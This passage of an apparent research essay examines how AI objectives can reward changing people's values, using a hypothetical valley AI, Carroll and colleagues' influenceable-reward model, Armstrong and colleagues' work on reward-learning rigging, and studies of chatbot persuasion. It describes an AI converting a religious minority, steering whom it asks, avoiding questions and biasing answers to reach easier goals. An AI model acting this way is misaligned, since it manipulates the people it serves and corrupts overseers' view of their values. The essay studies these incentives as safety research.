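| What people think they have | Deceiving them pays | Deceiving them and changing their values both pay |
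| What people actually have | Neither pays directly | Changing their values pays |

The reply moves the AI from the top row to the bottom row. To remove the gain from conversion, the designers would also have to move it to the left-hand column. The AI would then keep serving the forty's original values even if they later gave up the belief for good reasons unrelated to the AI. The bottom row also assumes the AI can tell what people actually have, which it can't always do when spirits are involved.

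How often the second assumption fails depends on how people react to losing a belief. Someone who stops believing in river spirits might come to see the river as mere water. Or she might decide that she had cared about the river itself all along, and oppose the dam as firmly as before. If all forty reacted this way, converting them would gain the AI nothing. The example assumes that they don't, but an AI with this incentive would do better if it also convinced them that a river without spirits is worthless.

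### Rulers who make their people more alike

Economists have modelled a similar choice made by governments. *Nation Building* (Alesina and Reich, 2013) asks why rulers in nineteenth-century Europe worked so hard to make their subjects more alike. The historian Eric Hobsbawm estimated that only 12–13% of France's population spoke French when the French Revolution began. Over the next century, the state introduced compulsory schooling in French, and in 1902 it banned sermons in Breton. *Nation-Building and Education* (Alesina, Giuliano and Reich, 2013), a later version of the same working paper, concentrates on the schools.

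In the model, people lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1 according to what they want from a government, and the government also has a position on the line. Someone at a distance *d* from the government gets

*g*(1 − *a* × *d*) + *y* − *r*

in each period. Here *g* is what a perfectly suitable government would be worth to them, *a* is how much distance matters, *y* is their income and *r* is their taxes. The government can pay to *homogenise* the population by some degree λ between 0 and 1, which reduces *a* to (1 − λ)*a* for everyone. More homogenisation gets steadily more expensive, but its effects last, so in the next period a government at the same position pays only for any further increase.

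A ruler at the midpoint of the line governs in the first period. In the second period, a democracy replaces him with probability *p*. The citizens then vote on whether to split the country in two, where to put the government in each country, and how much to homogenise. Splitting gives each half a government closer to what its citizens want, but each half must then pay for its own government.

A democracy homogenises until the cost of homogenising slightly more equals the benefit to the citizen at the median distance from the government. In an undivided country, that distance is 1/4, so the benefit is *g* × *a*/4. A ruler who is certain to stay in power does not homogenise, because he already has the government he wants and other people's dissatisfaction does not affect him. But a ruler who expects democracy to replace him may lose both his preferred policies and half of his country. If he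 homogenises enough beforehand, the citizens will choose to stay together and leave the government where he put it. The amount he chooses rises or stays the same as democracy becomes more likely, and it can exceed what any democracy would choose. In an extension of the model, homogenising also makes people less willing to overthrow him.

To test the model, Alesina and colleagues compared 172 countries between 1925 and 2004. They counted a country as having an education reform if primary school enrolment had risen by more than 10% over the previous decade, or by more than 20% in a stricter version. Autocracies that faced more government crises, revolutions or other internal conflict were more likely to have such a reform. All six estimates for the full sample showed this relationship, and five were statistically significant, one only at the 10% level. Alesina and colleagues call these correlations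 suggestive. Enrolment is also a rough measure of any attempt to change what people think, since governments build schools for other reasons too.

The model resembles the valley in several ways. Homogenisation leaves people where they are on the line, so they still want different things, but they mind less when the government provides something else. This is closer to the rite than to a common ontology. The model also explains why a ruler might prefer homogenising people to compensating them. Alesina and Reich point out that a country could instead transfer resources to the citizens whom the government suits least, but it might have to do so in every period, whereas a common language may last forever. Similarly, the barrier keeps the AI's score 34 points lower every year than it could be after a conversion, while the AI would have to convert people only once.

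Alesina and Reich also let the ruler choose between a method that burdens everyone equally and an "odious" one, such as repressing a minority culture, that mostly burdens the people furthest from him. He always prefers the odious method, and he homogenises at least as much when it is available as when it isn't. An AI would have a similar reason to prefer methods whose harms its score doesn't measure. If half of the 16 points lost in each year of converting were distress that the score left out, a three-year conversion would raise the AI's total score within four years of its start instead of five.

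Attempts to change people can also fail. Alesina and colleagues cite Cantoni and co-authors, who found that a new school curriculum in China moved students' views on markets and politics towards the government's. But they also cite Fouka, who found that banning German from American elementary schools strengthened German identity among the children of immigrants. Those affected were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War and more likely to give their own children German names.

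A risk of backlash would not necessarily deter the AI. Suppose a failed attempt made the forty so suspicious that they would no longer accept the barrier, and the AI had to leave the river alone for a score of 64. Failure would then lower the score by only 2 points a year, while success would raise it by 34. With a 50% chance of failure, a one-year attempt would still raise the expected total score if the horizon were at least three years. With a 90% chance of failure, the horizon would have to be at least 12 years.

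A secure dictator leaves people as they are because he doesn't care whether they are satisfied. An AI whose score counts everyone's satisfaction has an incentive to change them however secure it is. That makes it more like the democracy in the model, which homogenises people for their own benefit. But the citizens of a democracy vote on the policy, whereas nobody in the valley has voted to let the AI change their beliefs. A vote might not protect the forty, since the sixty could outvote them. Alesina and Reich also concede that it is odd for people to choose a policy that will change their own preferences, and suggest that such a choice makes more sense when parents are deciding how to educate their children.

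The model also treats very different policies as the same. Alesina and Reich give three readings of homogenisation: building roads to the capital, teaching a common language, and indoctrination. Only indoctrination changes what people want. A road is more like a better site for the dam, because it improves what people get without changing what they want. Positions on the line stand for languages, cultures and tastes, so they can't be true or false. A school that taught children to read French and a school that taught them there were no spirits in the river could have the same λ.

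## How a score based on current preferences rewards influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four colleagues, describes a model in which an AI can change the standards by which people judge it. The theorem that influence is rewarded over a long enough horizon comes from this model.

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*. The world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. One fixed reward function gives every step a number. Carroll and colleagues add a *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers everything inside a person that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model has five parts:

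1. a set of world states
2. a set of cognitive states
3. a set of actions
4. a transition rule, which gives the probability that an action moves the world to one state and the person to another
5. a reward function for each cognitive state.

The same event can therefore get different scores. The valley's current population gives a year with the dam a score of 60, and a population without believers would give it 100, even though the river is in the same state in both cases.

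Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should not usually count as a change in someone's reward function. If what a person wants from the AI changes only because they have learned a fact, it seems strange to say their values have changed. But methods that learn what people want from their ratings or clicks don't separate beliefs from preferences, so a change in either can alter the reward function the AI learns. One could model beliefs separately and judge each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct, but somebody would again have to decide which beliefs about the spirits are correct.

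### What counts as influence

To tell whether an AI has changed someone, we need to know how they would have developed without it. The model's baseline is an *inaction policy*, under which the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through, compared with inaction. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

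Suppose the forty believers in the valley would go on believing in the spirits if the AI did nothing. Converting them would then be influence, but building the low barrier would not, as long as it changed nobody's mind. But if the belief were already dying out, an AI that kept it alive would also be influencing people.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive doesn't depend on what the AI is trying to do. Some earlier definitions count only changes that help the AI score better, but theirs also counts side effects. An AI scored only on how randomly it acted would have an influence incentive if its random behaviour happened to change what people wanted.

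Influence need not involve persuasion either. Suppose the AI never mentions the spirits but builds the dam over the forty's objections, and they stop believing after ten years pass and nothing terrible happens. The dam scores 60 a year for ten years and 100 a year after that, so its total score is higher than the barrier's over any horizon of at least 12 years. An auditor who searched the AI's messages for arguments against the spirits would miss this influence.

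### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one person, Bob, and an AI that either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing at each step. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to being his ordinary self. Bob has a different reward function in each state:

| | AI shows him conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
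|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The *real-time objective* scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step. If R(*x*; θ) is the reward that a person in state θ gives to a step *x*, the AI maximises the expected sum of R(*x*ₜ; θₜ) over all the steps *t* in its horizon. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this, since each click depends on the user's state at the time.

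If Bob starts as his ordinary self, the totals are:

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

For any horizon longer than two steps, the AI does best by showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step. Ordinary Bob's objection counts only once, because from the second step onwards the score comes from Bob as a conspiracy theorist.

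Bob's two selves would also choose different policies. Ordinary Bob never wants to be shown conspiracy theories, even after he has come to believe them. If he judged every step of a three-step horizon, doing nothing would score 30 and showing him conspiracy theories would score −300. If the conspiracy theorist judged every step, doing nothing would score −300 and showing him conspiracy theories would score 300. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The valley is also normatively ambiguous, because the present population would choose the barrier and a population without believers would choose the dam.

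Most people would probably side with ordinary Bob, but the numbers alone don't justify this. The paper gives a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise anyway, she feels energised and wants it to keep nudging her. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. The valley's numbers would also stay the same if the forty opposed the dam because they wrongly thought it would burst.

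A defender of the real-time objective could reply that the numbers must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, his ordinary self should rate it far below −100, and lower still when the horizon is longer. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers, and the two selves would keep giving more extreme ratings forever. The objective only makes sense if numbers from different cognitive states are on the same scale. The valley's totals depend on this assumption both when adding up different people and when adding up the same people before and after a conversion.

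The real-time objective can favour influence that a person opposes both before and after it happens. In another of the paper's examples, the person's original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self rates them at 25 and 20, so both selves prefer inaction. Over three steps, inaction scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self rates both actions higher. An AI that serves a group could gain in the same way by spreading any outlook that makes people rate everything more highly, even if nobody ever wanted it to.

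### Why influence pays over a long enough horizon

The paper's first theorem covers cases that meet four conditions:

1. The person has two possible cognitive states, original and changed, and starts in the original one.
2. There are finitely many world states and actions, and each action has a certain result.
3. Only a particular influence action changes the person, and the AI can reach a world state where this action has that effect.
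4. Once changed, the person can't change back.

The theorem concerns the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit. If the AI can get a higher average after changing the person than it could ever get without changing them, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

An AI could take the shortest route to a world state where it can influence the person, do so, and then follow the policy with the higher average score. The route and the influence take a fixed number of steps, so any loss in score during those steps is also fixed. The gain from the higher average grows with the horizon. Once the horizon is long enough for the gain to exceed the loss, no policy that leaves the person unchanged can be the best one.

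The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bob's case doesn't meet the fourth condition, because he recovers as soon as the AI stops, yet influence is still the best policy. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be, or whether a system in training would discover the best policy.

### Applying the theorem to the valley

Carroll and colleagues remark that their model "seems easily adaptable" to a collective, with reward functions that represent the group's combined preferences, but they leave this to future work. The extension is simple for the valley because the proof uses cognitive states only to determine which reward function applies, so θ can describe either one person or a group.

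The beliefs of the whole population can therefore count as one cognitive state. In the original state, forty of the hundred people believe in the spirits, and in the changed state nobody does. Each state's reward function adds up everyone's satisfaction. A conversion that takes three years also fits the model if the world state records how much of the campaign the AI has completed. The influence action is then the final year's work.

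The long-run average score is 100 a year with conversion and the dam, and at most 66 a year with the barrier and no conversion. Every best policy therefore converts the forty if the horizon is long enough. Any points lost during the conversion affect only how long the horizon must be. Even if the campaign were so bitter that the valley scored 0 for a year, a one-year conversion would give a higher total over a horizon of three years or more, instead of two or more.

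A real valley would not meet the theorem's conditions, but relaxing them often leaves the incentive in place. People's beliefs can change one at a time, so if we track which of the forty still believe, the population has over a trillion possible states instead of two. But the AI needs to reach only one lasting state with an average above 66, and the state in which nobody believes qualifies.

The attempt might also fail. If the AI gets one attempt with a probability *p* of success, and failure again leaves it with 64 a year, the expected long-run average is 100*p* + 64(1 − *p*). This is above 66 whenever *p* is more than 1/18, so an AI with a long enough horizon would try even with a 6% chance of success.

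### Letting people judge at the end

People often judge an experience more accurately in hindsight, which might seem a reason to ask them at the end. The *final-reward objective* scores every step by the person's cognitive state at the end of the horizon, θₕ. It maximises the expected sum of R(*x*ₜ; θₕ).

Carroll and colleagues say this gives the AI "carte blanche" for influence, because the person's earlier judgements no longer count. In Bob's case, even a single step is enough. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates that step at 100, whereas his ordinary self would rate doing nothing at 10.

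In the valley, the AI could build the dam immediately, ignore the forty's distress for nine years and convert them in the tenth. Suppose the converted population looks back on each year of the dam as worth 100, and the year of converting still counts as 50:

| Ten-year plan | Real-time score | Final-reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier throughout | 660 | 660 |
| Convert first, then nine years of the dam | 950 | 950 |
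| Nine years of the dam, then convert | 590 | 950 |

The third plan scores worse than the barrier under the real-time objective, but as well as converting the forty first under the final-reward objective. The forty spend nine years watching what they believe is harm to the spirits, but this doesn't lower the AI's final-reward score because nobody minds by the end.

The paper compares this objective with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training favours responses that the second model scores highly. Raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. So a language model can score well by persuading raters through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out.

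The comparison works if each step is a *token* (a word or piece of a word), so that the rater's cognitive state can change as they read, and if raters return to the same starting state before each new response. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of preference change. If each step is instead a whole reply, standard RLHF optimizes only one step ahead. Rating a long conversation once at the end would be closer to the final-reward objective, while rating every reply would be closer to the real-time one.

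RLHF may therefore reward a language model for changing a rater's mind within one response, but this is far from rewarding a years-long campaign of influence. Raters are often not the system's future users, in which case the incentive is to influence the raters rather than the users.

### Models of whole populations

Researchers had modelled groups with changing preferences before Carroll and colleagues wrote. Parkes and Procaccia, in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, use a Markov decision process in which each state is a list of everyone's preferences, and a policy is a rule for choosing an outcome given that list. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) also uses Markov decision processes, and assumes the planner knows the probability of each change in people's preferences.

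Carroll and colleagues say that such work mostly ignores the incentives it creates. As they read Parkes and Procaccia, the best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if those actions lead people to agree later. In the valley, for example, the AI might let the river flood for a year. Suppose the flood leaves all hundred people 20% satisfied but convinces the forty that the spirits have gone. The AI scores 20 that year and 100 in each later year with the dam, so over a horizon of three years or more it scores higher than it would with the barrier.

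Later work on groups has mostly taken up other questions. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that AI systems could shift a society's preferences by changing enough individual ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to keep a model up to date as a society's values change. The method learns a small set of basic reward functions once, then works out how much weight each new rater gives each one. Any aggregation method, such as a voting rule, can then combine the raters' preferences. The method responds only after values have changed. If the AI had caused the change, the update would make the converted values its new target.

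Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, extend the study of influence from one user to a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They represent each person's values as a point in space. At every step, four things move the point: random exploration, the average values of the person's neighbours, the person's experience of what works in current conditions, and the assistant. The assistant keeps a running average, *M*, of the person's past values and pulls their current values, *V*, towards *M* by α(*M* − *V*), where α is the strength of the assistant's influence.

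Tomašev and colleagues find that the main danger is *lock-in*, in which people keep their old values after conditions have changed, because each assistant pulls its user towards the user's past values. People in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a person and an assistant can go on trusting each other while the values of both become less suited to current conditions. The model also assumes that some set of values suits each group's conditions best, which is easier to accept for habits of cooperation than for beliefs about spirits.

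These assistants follow a fixed rule and don't maximise a score for the whole population. But the same equation could describe conversion if a single AI chose *M* for everyone and gave them all the same target. If α were 0.1 and nothing else influenced them, each person would move more than halfway to that target in seven steps.

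## Steering what the AI learns about people's values

In these models, people's standards change but the AI knows how each outcome will score under each standard. A real system has to learn what people value while it is acting, often from their answers and choices. It may then be able to raise its score without changing anybody's mind. Suppose the AI in the valley doesn't know what would harm the spirits, and plans to take an elder's word for it. One elder thinks a yearly rite would keep the spirits content even with a dam. Another thinks nothing would keep them content with a dam. The AI expects 99 a year from the dam and the rite if it asks the first elder, but at most 66, from the barrier, if it asks the second, so it asks the first. But the forty agree with the second elder, so the dam and the rite actually score 59.

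Asking the first elder influences nobody in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because everyone believes what they would have believed anyway. It is an example of *rigging*, in which an AI steers the process by which it learns its goal towards a goal that is easier to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when an AI can do this.

### A child who asks a parent

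In the main example, a child choosing between two careers asks one parent which to pursue, and the parent's answer settles the question. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who ends up with it scores 10, while a child who ends up with the goal of becoming a doctor scores 1.

The child's *prior*, meaning the probabilities it starts with, determines what kind of learning this is:

| What the child believes beforehand | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Kind of learning |
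|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is *riggable* if the AI's policy affects its expected goal, which is the probability-weighted average of its possible goals. In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

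Learning is *unriggable* if the expected goal is the same whatever the AI does from any point onwards. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with an AI whose goal depends on how a coin has landed. If the AI looks at the coin, it becomes certain of one of two equally likely goals, so the expected goal is the same as if it hadn't looked. If it sets the coin to heads, the expected goal changes.

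Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on the environment, so that the AI can discover the goal but not affect it. When the parents agree, their shared answer is a fact about the environment, and asking either of them reveals it. In the middle row, there is no such fact. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, so banking would have to be the right goal. Asking the father instead would make medicine the right goal. The goal therefore depends on what the child does as well as on what the parents think.

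Formally, a learning process gives each reward function *R* a probability P(*R* | *h*) after each complete history *h* of actions and observations. The AI maximises the expected value of

Σ P(*R* | *h*) × *R*(*h*),

where the sum covers all the reward functions it might learn. Like the final-reward objective, this scores everything the AI has done by the standard that applies at the end.

A learning process can look careful and still be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI will accept the honest guard's answer once it is certain which guard is honest. If it is nearly certain, expects him to say "cake", and would find death much easier to provide, it could stop investigating so that it never has to accept his answer. It could also force him to say "death"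 before it is certain which guard is honest.

### Choosing what every goal counts as worse

A riggable AI may choose an action that is worse by every goal it is considering. Suppose a child adopts the career goal named by whichever parent it asks, and pursuing banking scores 10 points while pursuing medicine scores 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", but asking the mother loses a point whichever goal the child ends up with. The child asks the mother, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father scores only 1. But if the goal were the same whichever parent the child asked, asking the father would score one point more: 10 instead of 9 for banking, or 1 instead of 0 for medicine.

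Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never makes this kind of sacrifice when learning is unriggable. When learning is riggable, they prove that some relabelling of the goals would lead to one. A relabelling replaces the goals the AI might learn, but keeps the rules by which its actions and observations select among them. Their proof takes the last point at which a choice between two actions, A and B, affects the expected goal. It then assigns these scores:

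| | By the goal the AI expects after A | By the goal the AI expects after B |
|---|---|---|
| AI does A | 1 | −1 |
| AI does B | 2 | 0 |

B scores one point higher than A under both goals. But the AI does A, because it expects to end up with the first goal and a score of 1 if it does A, and with the second goal and a score of 0 if it does B.

The theorem doesn't imply that a riggable system will make such a sacrifice with the goals it actually has. If designers could rescale the goals so that all were equally easy to achieve, the AI would have little reason to prefer learning one over another.

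### Why unriggable learning is not enough

In another of the paper's examples, an AI is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is for that color to win. Before the toss, the AI can invert its goal without changing the side it will play. White's victory is the goal half the time whether or not the AI inverts, so the learning process is unriggable. But the AI will invert, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

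An unriggable learning process can also become riggable when the AI gets more information. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives the example of a robot in the child's position that finds one of the parents' diaries. Suppose each parent was equally likely to give either answer, and the robot learns from the diary that the father would say "doctor". Asking him now scores 1, while asking the mother has an expected score of 5.5, so the robot has a reason to avoid the father. If the parents had agreed on an answer, a diary would have changed the expected score for asking either parent by the same amount.

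Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. If the goal depends only on the environment, the AI's expected goal is an average over the environments it considers possible, and its policy can't change that average. The converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected goal after every history, but the new process may need a different set of possible environments. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* imagines a ghost that has already picked the robot's career and will possess whichever parent the robot asks. The robot would have the same chance of hearing each answer as before, but it would now be learning a fact settled in advance.

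This converse means that an AI could learn in an uninfluenceable way and still invert its goal at chess, because the two processes have the same best policy. Suppose it believes that its goal is already fixed, but that inverting will make the coin land the other way. If the goal is for white to win, the AI will play white if it does nothing and black if it inverts. It still expects each side of the coin half the time, and it still inverts so that it can lose on purpose. Under this strange belief, the process meets the definition of uninfluenceable learning. The definition is therefore useful only to the extent that the AI's list of possible environments is sensible. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* similarly worries that a prior that rules out influence over people's values may rest on strange assumptions if those values clearly can be influenced.

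### Needless questions and questions not asked

Armstrong and colleagues also tried the parent example on a 4 × 3 grid. At the start, the father is one square west of the agent, the mother is two squares east, money is just north and a stethoscope is just south. The money is worth 10 if the goal is banking, the stethoscope is worth 1 if the goal is medicine, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it reaches. If it asks neither parent, its goal remains half banking and half medicine.

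A second agent treats whatever the mother would say as the right goal, whether or not it asks her. The paper also uses this goal to calculate the standard agent's true score. The researchers trained both agents 1,000 times for each prior with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation from experience.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Score by the goal it learns | True score | Second agent's score |
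|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

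In the first case, the standard agent can already predict the mother's answer, but its goal becomes banking only when it hears her say so. So it takes five steps to reach the money instead of one, which is worse by both goals. In the second case, it can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither. Half of the money's value is 5, more than it could get from the stethoscope. In the third case, it asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong answer whenever the parents disagree.

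These agents had only 36 possible states to explore, so they could find such strategies easily. A large system in training might not.

The AI in the valley would also have an incentive not to ask people what they want. Suppose it starts out unsure whether the forty object to the dam or want it as much as their neighbours do. It gives each possibility a 50% chance, and changes these probabilities only if it asks the forty. By its estimate, the dam scores (60 + 100)/2 = 80. If it can predict that they will object, it can also predict that asking would leave it with the barrier and a score of 66. So it builds the dam without asking, and the true score is 60.

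### Learning from what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues' repair is to make the AI learn from answers that it can't affect. They compare three instructions about a goal written on paper in an envelope:

1. If the AI must pursue the goal that somebody wrote an hour ago, it can't change the goal.
2. If it must pursue the goal that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write an easy one itself.
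3. If it must pursue the goal that somebody would have written in the next hour had nobody turned the AI on, it can still write its own message, but this tells it nothing about what the other message would have been.

The third instruction is an example of *counterfactual learning*. The designers choose a fixed default policy, and the AI treats as correct whatever the original learning process would have concluded under that policy. In an environment μ, the probability of a reward function *R* is then

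Σ P(*h* | default policy, μ) × P(*R* | *h*),

where the sum covers every complete history *h*. The AI may be unsure which environment it is in, but its actions don't change the answer. The second agent on the grid learned in this way, with a default policy of walking to the mother.

Whose answer counts as right depends on the default policy. If the default had been to walk to the father, the same method would have made his answer correct. In the valley, a default policy of interviewing only the sixty would be just as uninfluenceable as one of interviewing everybody, even though it would leave out the forty.

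Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make learning unriggable algebraically, by adding a correction to the goal after each action. In one of their examples, an AI that started with two possible goals, *R* and *R*′, can end up with 1.5*R* − 0.5*R*′. If *R* and *R*′ were the values of two groups of people, the AI would gain by making the second group worse off.

Both repairs require designers to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. They also note that someone must define terms such as "asking" and "parent" for the AI. A definition of "what the believers would have said about the spirits" would be at least as hard to write.

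In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) identify two further problems. A counterfactual learner may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. It may also have an incentive to find out more about what people would have said, even by interrogating them forcefully. For a religious minority, this could mean intrusive questions about private beliefs. To let people correct the learning process itself, Everitt and colleagues suggest an AI that plans as though that process will never change, and so has no reason to stop people from changing it.

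An AI can have a reason to change people even if its learning process is uninfluenceable. The commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an AI that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its human teacher smile. Nothing can change that goal, but the AI could still achieve it by drugging the teacher. Similarly, an AI that correctly learned its goal was to satisfy everyone in the valley by their current values would still gain by converting the forty.

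Uninfluenceable learning therefore removes the gain from conversion only if the goal it identifies doesn't reward changing people. The commenter thinks the definition needs further constraints that treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment. One such constraint is a path-specific objective, which excludes any gain that comes through changes in people.

### Whom to ask, in which words, and after which explanation

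The parent example has one learner and one correct goal, but an AI that serves a group has to learn many people's values and combine them. One reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* noted that preferences differ and suggested giving each guard whatever he says he wants, so that the honest guard gets cake and the liar dies. This doesn't work when people have to share one outcome, as they do in a valley with only one river.

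The definition of rigging still applies to groups. *Probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* points out that if an AI expects to learn nothing more about its goal, a 50% probability that a reward function is correct has the same effect as giving that function a weight of one half in a sum. An AI that can steer its probabilities towards an easier goal could therefore steer the weights it gives to different groups in the same way.

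Suppose 60% of the villagers want the dam, but the AI doesn't know this. It asks villagers at random, one at a time, and assumes that the whole valley is divided like those it has asked. If it must stop after one person, its estimate of support is 60% on average. Now suppose it asks a second person only when the first opposes the dam. The first person supports it 60% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%. About 24% of the time, an opponent comes first and a supporter second, which gives 50%. The average estimate is now about 72%, although the AI chose everyone at random and reported every answer accurately. Deciding in advance how many people to ask would prevent this.

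Being able to choose its words gives the AI another way to rig what it learns. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that gets a reward when a user enters the correct password. The learning process is unriggable while the bot can send only one specific message, but becomes riggable once it can send any message, because the bot then gains by telling the user the password while pretending to ask for it.

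An AI that asks people about their values can steer the answers less obviously, through its choice of questions. Suppose it asks the forty only how much they would like the look of the river with a dam. They honestly answer 0.6 on the usual scale, but have no chance to mention the spirits. The AI then expects the dam to score 60 + 40 × 0.6 = 84, while the barrier could score at most 82, even if the forty thought it looked perfect.

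The AI can also choose what happens to people before it asks what they value. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of somebody who would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI can't rig its learning if it follows the best policy for a fixed prior over what the person really wants. The post replies that the AI still needs assumptions about how behaviour reveals values. If it assumes that people know their own values, it might conclude that this person wants heroin if somebody forces it on them first. The AI would then force it on them without rigging its learning, as judged by its own prior. Shah agrees that bad assumptions can lead to bad behaviour, but doesn't count this as rigging.

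In the valley, the AI could ask the forty about the dam before or after a talk on how a rite might console the spirits. If the talk would persuade them, the AI has a reason to give it first. Counterfactual learning would prevent the AI from choosing the order, but the designers would still have to choose one for the default policy. If the default interview includes no explanation and somebody opposes the dam only because of a mistake about fish, the AI's record of their values will include that mistake. If the interview includes an explanation, whoever writes it can influence all hundred answers.

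## Evidence that AI systems change beliefs and make them more alike

The valley example assumes that the forty give up their belief in the spirits within one year or three. How closely real AI systems resemble the one in the valley depends on whether they can change people's beliefs, whether their training rewards them for it, and whether people's beliefs become more alike as a result. Most of the evidence concerns the first question. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a chatbot to persuade people and measure how much their beliefs change. This shows what the chatbot can do on request, but not what it would do if nobody had asked and its score depended on how satisfied people were.

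### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could use evidence to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists have often explained such belief by the needs it satisfies, such as control or security, which suggests that evidence would do little to weaken it. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers passed all this to the model and told it to change the person's mind. The participant and the model then exchanged messages for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something else.

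In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Ten days and two months later, the beliefs of participants in the first experiment had not significantly moved back. Their average belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points immediately after the conversation, although each person had discussed only one theory.

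The experiment wasn't about religion, but two of its findings are relevant to it. The effect was smaller among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, but it was still about 6 points. The effect also didn't differ consistently with how religious participants were.

These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors, but the basic finding still looks sound. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science*, explains that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added spurious rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers rather than 2,190, and still show an average reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students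 had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect for theories about health in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*.

However, most of the people whom the AI tried to persuade in the first experiment still believed the theory afterwards. Only 27.4% ended up below the midpoint of the scale. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton said that the needs that had drawn people to these theories would remain.

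But even a partial loss of confidence could change an AI's plans. Suppose the forty start certain that a dam would harm the spirits, and conversations with the AI reduce their confidence to 80%. They all still think the dam would probably harm the spirits, but if their satisfaction changes in proportion, each now gives the dam 0.2 instead of 0, and the barrier 0.62 instead of 0.6. The dam scores 68 and the barrier 66.8, so the AI builds the dam.

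AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI that argued for the theory raised people's belief in it, and the safeguards in standard GPT-4o did little to prevent this. Participants also liked this AI better than the one that argued against the theory, and trusted AI more afterwards.

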